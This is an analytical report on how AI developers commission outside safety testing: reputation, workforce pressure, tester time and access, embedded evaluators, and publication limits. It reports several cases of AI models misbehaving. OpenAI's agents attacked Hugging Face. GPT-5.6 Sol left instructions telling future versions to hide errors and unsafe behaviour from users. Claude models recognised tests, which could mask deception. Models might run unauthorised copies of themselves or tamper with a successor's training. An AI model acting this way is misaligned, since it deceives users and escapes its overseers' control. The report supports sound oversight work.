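In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Some results favoured the other company's models. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude in the tests, which simulated high-stakes situations. A company that cared only about appearances would not have published such a result.

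Outsiders have also made companies easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI companies on whether they had commissioned external testing before release, with "no" as one of the listed answers. OpenAI named its testers and said they had received both early checkpoints of o3 and the final candidates for launch, whereas ARC Evals had tested only earlier versions of GPT-4. Asking every company the same question makes a missing test visible, and reputation has little effect without that visibility.

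For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), MIT Technology Review asked the signatories of the 2023 White House commitments what they had done in the year since. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed the answers, found it unclear whether the companies would have taken the same measures without the commitments.

### Practices that rivals did not match

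More burdensome practices have spread less among developers. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition makes sense mainly if competitors had not made a similar pledge.

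Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, a comparable model, that June, but it did so at the White House's request.

In November, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The gap suggests that the benefit to a company's reputation can justify a short delay that rivals don't share, but not a long one.

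### How high the norm settles

Critics of the race to the top doubt that it will go far enough, because rivals only have to match what their audience can see. Customers and journalists notice that a company has named METR or Apollo Research as its evaluator, but few can tell which systems the evaluators could not access. Once every leading developer has a respected evaluator, deeper access earns little extra credit, so competition may leave testing well short of what safety requires. In their open letter, evaluators try to raise the standard by telling the public what to look for, including access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees.

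Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, thinks the present arrangements are too small, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would still rather have the six than nobody, but he notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

Even generous access may not be enough, because the tests are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results far beyond the settings in which evaluators test a model (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A developer could therefore fully comply with the norm and still release a dangerous model.

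Some critics reject the race itself. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company also draws others into a race for more powerful AI. Since Amodei concedes that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay.

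Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution. His proposed law would have government agencies or licensed third parties test models, and would let the government block unsafe ones. He and many of his critics both want the law to set the standard, but they disagree about whether the voluntary stage helps. Safety frameworks show the risk that a law will adopt a voluntary norm along with its weaknesses. California's SB 53 required companies to publish these frameworks but let the companies decide most of the content. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy alongside it.

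## The workforce account: pressure from employees and recruits

On the workforce account, developers must accept independent scrutiny to hire and keep the people who can train or test the most capable models, many of whom worry about the dangers of AI. Few people have these skills, so those who do have little trouble finding another job. Hiring was Amodei's main example of a race to the top. Employees are also better placed than customers to press for serious testing, because the researchers who built a model often know which version the evaluators saw and for how long.

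### Leaving and speaking up

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can either leave or stay and complain. In this account, recruits who turn down a developer's offer also count as leaving. A manager will listen more closely to a complaint from someone who could easily resign. But resignations can also weaken protest, because the people who care most tend to go first, which leaves their colleagues with fewer allies.

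Testing can be worthwhile even if it affects few researchers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer employs 200 senior researchers, 10% of them leave each year, and each departure costs it $20 million. If outside tests costing $10 million a year cut the rate to 9%, two more researchers stay and the developer saves $40 million. Outsiders could not detect this, since chance alone would move the yearly number of departures by about four. The workforce account could therefore be true without a detectable effect on staff numbers, and the public evidence for it consists mostly of individual cases.

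### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. About 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned, although some safety researchers distrusted him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that several researchers who later left over safety appear not to have signed.

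By May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about safety had left OpenAI. They included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI had fired two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he gave up equity so he could criticise the company later. OpenAI then closed the Superalignment team.

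In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the "Right to Warn" letter. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and four of those were still there, as Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators
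- a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who go public after internal channels fail

The signers argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, so they asked for protection for themselves, not for outside testing.

In July, three anonymous OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May deadline. One said the company had planned its launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the process had been stressful for staff, according to Ayag, in *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*. In that account, the employees objected to the haste, not to a lack of outside testers.

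An announcement Altman made in August is the best evidence that staff pressure led to outside testing that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that he promised the American institute early access to OpenAI's next model. He also repeated the 20% pledge that Leike had accused the company of breaking, and said OpenAI had removed the exit terms that let it take back departing employees' stock options. Altman evidently saw government testing as part of his response to staff complaints.

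OpenAI was also under pressure from US senators, who had written to Altman in July about "emerging safety concerns", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In August the institute announced its agreement with OpenAI alongside one with Anthropic, which was gaining safety researchers from OpenAI at the time. The government's desire for access to both companies' models explains the two agreements better than discontent among OpenAI's staff does.

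Later departures were mixed. John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic that August, and the safety lead Lilian Weng left in November. But Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who ran the team responsible for catastrophic risks, gave up that job in 2025 to work on healthcare inside the company, which does not look like a protest. In late 2025 at least two OpenAI economists reportedly quit because the company had become reluctant to publish unflattering findings about AI and the economy. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, defended this approach, telling staff that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects (Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*).

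### What the July 2026 letter asked for

Far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. An early version had 1,171 signatures from employees of several developers, and the total later reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers.

The signers' only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are. The signers mentioned strengthening oversight and building on existing work to monitor model releases. They did not ask for outside evaluators,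 and the letter would not have obliged their employers to do anything.

The letter is also hard to describe as pressure from below, since Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore risked little by signing.

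Staff sometimes organise against their employers' plans. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. No staff letter of that size is known to have demanded outside testing.

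### The resignation before Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

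Four days later Amodei published the essay in which he pledged to bring in embedded evaluators. CNBC (2026) reports that his call for a slower pace came after the departure of researchers who had voiced fears about the technology. The timing fits the workforce account, and agreement from a senior scientist must have been harder to ignore than a stranger's criticism. But the Hugging Face breach, one of the reasons Amodei gave, would have required a response even if no one had resigned.

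Coxon hadn't asked for evaluators either. Newsit, a Greek news site, reports that he considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought no company could develop such powerful AI responsibly without state intervention or a coordinated slowdown. SDP Noticias' *Jacob Coxon renuncia a Anthropic y deja la industria* (2026) reports that he urged researchers at the companies to use the moment to ask for different conditions. If his resignation did prompt the pledge, Anthropic responded with a measure it could take without governments or other companies.

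A public resignation also affects people outside the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had stressed responsible development to investors. It may have worried more about what investors would think of the researcher's reasons for leaving than about losing him. If so, the resignation influenced the company through its reputation.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

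Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside team from METR and Redwood Research. Both were also campaigning to preserve monitorability, meaning people's ability to follow a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving.

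The three gave their side on X and in a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Korbak wrote that the company had told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a claim that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The three wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

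Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and ignored her request to revoke that access, and she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. In its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It also told NPR that the three had broken rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined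 to comment.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have told METR something that OpenAI's rules barred. Those rules may also have been unclear, since the researchers say the company was writing its procedures during the investigation. OpenAI has published neither the evidence nor the particular rules, perhaps for sound legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check its claim. The researchers' denials are just as hard to check. Some people doubt OpenAI's claim because of the company's record. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company used a pretext to fire him after he took security concerns to the board.

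The researchers' first recommendation was that OpenAI keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI's leaders said they "strongly" agreed with all three recommendations, but Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that they would have said so whether or not they meant it. He thought an early test would be whether the company set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety groups, which the researchers had also asked for.

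If OpenAI did fire people for cooperating with evaluators, it cared more about controlling information than about pleasing safety researchers, which counts against the workforce account. If it fired them for serious misconduct, the dismissals are weak evidence of why it tests. In either case, colleagues may have become more cautious. Balesni described former colleagues who feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators who don't know which records exist need employees willing to mention them, and Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, argued that embedded evaluation depends on trust between safety researchers, executives and evaluators.

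### What former staff said of the November agreements

Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR. The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop METR, but the company had said on 9 October that it was already finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Korbak was still dissatisfied. He said the terms contradicted Altman's pledge and treated the evaluators as contractors hired for particular tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a Russian site's retelling of NPR's reporting. He has a grievance against the company, but he also knows from the Hugging Face investigation what outside investigators need. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent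 at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint, partly because OpenAI limits which employees some of the evaluators may speak to. If OpenAI had mainly been trying to reassure its safety researchers, it would probably have offered terms that the researchers most familiar with such work could defend.

### Surveys and recruits

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. Among the respondents, 98% agreed at least somewhat that the leading developers should commission third-party audits of their models. But the researchers picked the experts, who were not a random sample of developers' staff. Respondents could also agree without giving anything up, and the survey didn't ask whether they would turn down a job over the issue.

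Evidence that recruits choose an employer for its outside testing is even weaker. Amodei says that some people pick Anthropic because of a particular practice, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Newsit, but that reputation covers much more than outside testing, and he left in less than a year. Leike and Schulman also went to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, but Schulman left within about six months for Thinking Machines, a start-up.

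These anecdotes involve a few prominent people, none of whom is known to have named external testing as the reason for a move. No published survey appears to have asked job candidates about it. Developers could supply better evidence from exit interviews and from candidates' reasons for declining offers, but they have little reason to publish it.

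## Whether testers get enough time and access

A company's reasons for commissioning a test are hard to observe, but evaluators' reports and system cards often record how long the test lasted and what access the evaluators had. A developer needs to give evaluators enough time and access to find problems if it wants to learn about its model, but not if it only wants a respected name in its system card. A short test doesn't prove indifference, though, because the developer may expect more days to add little.

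### From months to days

The April 2025 Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. People familiar with the testing said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Some testers of o3, which was about to launch, got less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing.

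OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation saves time on a fixed set of questions but helps much less with dangers that nobody has written a test for. The dangers that took two months to find in GPT-4 may have been of this kind.

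The table compares this account with other documented tests. The figures for the two Claude Sonnet models come from Charnock and colleagues, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card. Rows marked "history" describe practice before 2026.

| Model or product | Evaluator | Time before release | Version tested | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 (history) | ARC Evals and outside experts | Six months for some testers | Several early versions; ARC Evals never had the released one | Queries, and no fine-tuning for ARC Evals |
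| o3, 2025 (history) | Several organisations | Less than a week for some | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Queries |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 (history) | Outside evaluators | One week | Pre-release version | Unclear |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 (history) | UK AISI | Months, from May 2025 | Unreleased safeguards | Helpful-only models and the monitoring programs' reasoning |
| GPT-5, 2025 (history) | Several organisations | Unclear | Early checkpoints | Queries and some of OpenAI's own results |
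| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 (history) | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Less than a week | Pre-release version | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under two weeks | Early checkpoints | Queries |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | METR, UK AISI | Unclear | Early version (METR) | Software tasks (METR), practice network (UK AISI) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | Unclear | Final checkpoint | Version without safeguards, raw chain of thought, questionnaire |
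| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Unclear | Pre-release version | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | None | None before release |

Apollo Research also examined GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with pre-release checkpoints, according to its *Scheming research*.

In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI months to attack its safeguards but gave some testers of o3 only days. One possible reason is that safeguard findings are easier to act on, since a company can repair a filter without delaying the launch, while a dangerous ability in the model itself may force a delay.

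### What extra days buy

The European code's example of 20 business days is four working weeks. Charnock and colleagues explain that with one to three weeks, evaluators can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and use tools they already have. This will uncover obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of a model's abilities. Evaluators usually lack time to design a new test, adapt an old one, build software that lets the model work at its best, or repeat runs that failed.

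Suppose a team has five working days and 100 hacking tasks. It spends Monday connecting the model to a set of practice computers and runs the tasks on Tuesday. The model fails 40 of them. On Wednesday the team reads the records and finds that in 15 of the failures the practice computer had crashed. It fixes the fault and repeats those 15 tasks on Thursday. The model solves ten of them, which raises its score from 60% to 70%, and on Friday the team writes its report. The team can report that the model solves at least 70% of the tasks, but it hasn't found out whether better instructions, more attempts or further training would have raised the score again.

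According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of the model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. The model's output often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to develop and decided not to give a formal assessment. It had raised a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception might have reflected an ability to recognise tests.

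Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's decision, even though doing so didn't help the model's image. But it released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment. A developer that badly wanted the assessment would have sent Apollo a checkpoint earlier or postponed the launch.

More time doesn't always help, because evaluators who start 20 business days early may test a model too different from the final product. For o3, OpenAI provided early checkpoints and then launch candidates, which addresses this problem if evaluators have time to test both. Four weeks may also be too short, judging by the GPT-4 tester's account. Extra staff can make up for some lost days, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

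### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for describing outside tests. Each level combines what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, sometimes without its safeguards and with its reasoning visible | The basics, such as its hidden standing instructions and yes-or-no statements about internal results | Minor updates and low-risk models |
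| AL2 | Also see some of its internal numbers and fine-tune it on their own data | Also the methods behind internal tests, the share of sensitive training data and the performance of safety filters | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | See and change its internal states, and retrain it towards goals they set | Full internal test reports, red-teaming records and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Step-changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

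Seeing a model's internal numbers, rather than only querying it, matters most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. If a million users each asked it once, about 100 of them would get the answer. An evaluator who can see the probability of each successive word can multiply those probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is, without waiting for it to appear.

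Testers can query a model with only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on how well they choose the inputs. Querying has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. With full access, evaluators can look inside the model for signals linked to lying.

Under this scheme, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly AL1, since a version without safeguards and a raw chain of thought both count as black-box access. This access was far more useful than what an ordinary customer gets. But Charnock and colleagues would suggest AL2 for a large jump in capability, and the White House considered GPT-5.6 powerful enough that it asked OpenAI to limit the release.

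### Why testing the final version is not enough

Apollo Research argues that some of the worst dangers could arise while a developer uses a model internally, before there is a final version to test. Even without a public release, a model that worked against its developer might run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.

Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model. An evaluator who queries a finished model from outside can't tell whether the developer's monitoring covers every place the model runs, or how staff respond to alarms. Apollo Research concludes that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

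Training records can hold another kind of evidence. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during its training, to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI found this itself, so the case doesn't prove that outside testers were necessary, but it does show that they would have to examine training records to find such behaviour.

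Testing the final version is still useful because that is the model the public gets. But a developer that mainly wanted to learn about dangers would also want outsiders to test earlier versions, while it could still change how it trained the model.

### The embedded assessments

Embedded evaluators can examine training, monitoring and internal use as they happen. The assessments developers have agreed to so far differ greatly in length and scope.

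| Assessment | People and time | Scope and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal agents | Narrow subject, short visit |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Small team, six days | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | No queries to the model involved, no direct access to infrastructure data |
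| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | One person each, three weeks | Monitoring system, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorted, on company devices |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert control in training, tests or internal use | Agreed claims, models, periods and staff |
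| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on further requests |

The two exercises lasted three weeks each, no longer than the pre-release tests that Charnock and colleagues consider too short, yet testers in both found weaknesses. Working inside the company on a live system seems to have partly made up for the short time.

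The six-day investigation gave evaluators too little time and access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the attack produced so much material that METR and Redwood had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An advance agreement with evaluators who already know the company's systems would let an investigation start faster.

Apollo Research's pilot will take about 100 person-weeks if all six people work full time for four months, compared with three for METR's first visit to Anthropic. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide training data and reinforcement learning records, including the rewards the model received, and will let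 Apollo query intermediate checkpoints.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to raw chains of thought, selected tests, many records of earlier runs and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can also use some of its own tools, but it says this is not "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

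OpenAI also plans two assessments by METR. According to terms that thezvi quotes, the first covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints and read monitoring records. These are substantial powers, but METR can use them only on training that OpenAI has selected. The second assessment, under a preliminary agreement, will examine OpenAI's monitoring.

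### Whom evaluators may talk to

OpenAI limits Apollo Research's access to employees as well as records. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names, UA.News reports. If another employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

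In that report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to staff. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the chat system where employees discuss their daily work. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators because employees "tell you what you're missing".

This objection is stronger than a general complaint about narrow access, because evaluators often learn which records to ask for from a chance remark or a chat thread. The approval rule may also add to the caution that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers probably caused.

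OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It also has a process for confirming what they learn informally, which affects what they may publish. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models most important for checking current safety claims.

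Apollo Research can probably answer its four questions with the records it will receive, but it is less likely to discover another question that OpenAI didn't think to include. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get any further information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is.

### The developers' reasons for limits

Developers say they limit access mainly to protect security and secrets. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. In extreme cases, full access to a model's internals could also let someone reconstruct its weights.

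Other industries manage similar risks without excluding inspectors. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising evaluators, separating them from unrelated work, restricting what they take off site and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. OpenAI already uses several of these precautions. The METR and Redwood researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on waiting periods.

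These precautions let evaluators see sensitive material while making it harder to take away. A list of approved contacts also restricts what evaluators can learn. OpenAI can still defend the list on grounds of secrecy, since an evaluator who hears about an unrelated project will remember it, whatever device they use. The same argument applies to Slack, which holds far more than safety discussions. But a narrower rule, such as supervised searches for particular subjects, would protect most secrets and let evaluators learn more.

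Staff time is a weaker reason, since standard contracts and a single coordinator would reduce the burden. OpenAI has also agreed to host six Apollo researchers for four months, which must take far more staff time than keeping a pre-release checkpoint available for another two weeks.

Delay is probably the most important limit on testing before a launch. A four-week delay can lose a developer much of its lead when rivals release new models every few weeks. A developer can avoid some of that delay by sharing checkpoints earlier, or by keeping evaluators inside the company so they don't start from scratch with each model.

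Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Transluce has promised to report which of its access requests OpenAI declines. If every system card also gave the dates on which evaluators received each version, readers could check whether tests get longer once a developer has vetted evaluators and set them up inside the company. If the tests stayed short, the wish to launch quickly would be a better explanation than security or staff time.

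## Whether testers can publish unfavourable findings

An evaluator with enough time and access to find a serious problem may be unable to tell the public about it. Developers can restrict publication in three ways, and one contract can include all of them. A confidentiality agreement requires the evaluator to keep secret whatever information the contract defines as confidential. A right of prior approval lets the developer delay or stop a whole report. A redaction right lets it remove passages before a report is published. Each of these makes a favourable report less convincing, because an unfavourable one might not have been published.

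### The clauses OpenAI published

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in an appendix to its post on external testing. The excerpts seem to come from at least two contracts, because some use the term "Supplier" for the tester and another refers to a "Researcher".

Under its agreement with OpenAI, a Supplier may use its results for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial and discloses nothing confidential without permission. OpenAI must also approve the text in writing before publication. Confidential information includes almost anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products or research, along with the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement. A tester bound by these terms could not cite them to explain why its report lacked detail, unless OpenAI had made them public.

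Results from unreleased models are confidential too. The definition covers OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and whatever the tester creates or discovers by using them. If an unreleased model gives dangerous instructions, the tester must keep secret both the instructions and the fact that the model gave them. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this, since rivals could learn from test results what an unannounced product can do.

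Under the contract, whether a model is public depends on its status "at the time of Supplier's proposed publication date", so a launch can allow testers to publish a previously confidential finding. But the definition of a non-public model includes "versions and snapshots" that OpenAI has not released. Evaluators often work with early checkpoints and helpful-only versions, which normally never reach the public. On a literal reading, results from both stay confidential after the launch. If OpenAI cancelled a model because of a bad finding, that finding would also stay confidential.

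Under the Supplier terms, testers still need approval to publish after a launch. The Researcher terms are looser because they end confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allow a non-commercial paper to include results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available.

Suppose a researcher finds in June that a checkpoint helps with a cyberattack in 30 of 100 trials. OpenAI retrains the model and launches it in July, and the researcher repeats the test on the public version and gets 5 of 100. Under the looser terms the researcher can publish the second result freely but needs OpenAI's approval to publish the first, for at least two years. Readers would learn that the product is fairly safe without learning how much that depended on a late repair. (The figures are invented.)

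### How OpenAI used its powers over METR

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check for confidential material and not interfere with its conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

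This legal right affects how much readers can rely on one of METR's conclusions. METR judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing the opposite conclusion, which makes the reassuring one weaker evidence than if METR had been free to publish either, even though nobody suggests that METR biased its judgement.

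### Redactions that readers can see

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage its work. It gave METR both the full text and a redacted version, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions as fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and what internal research it was doing. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred in the text and gave misuse risk and commercial sensitivity as its reasons. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the removed material.

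METR also checked whether any redactions mattered to its own assessment and found one group that did. These passages covered how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended summarising them. The final report states that Anthropic had shared such an estimate with METR.

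METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it also published its disagreements. The main one was that the model might pursue bad aims without writing down any reasoning that would reveal them. The final review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic corrected its report. Publishing both sets of numbers helps because readers of a final review usually can't tell whether the company fixed a problem or talked the reviewer out of it. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of its key assumptions, so it published the questions.

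In its 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR included a standard assurance that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted information important to METR's conclusions.

METR and Redwood Research had less freedom to publish after their three weeks examining OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They told readers about this restriction and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found.

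### The November 2026 terms

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with embedded evaluators improved on these terms. Apollo Research will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

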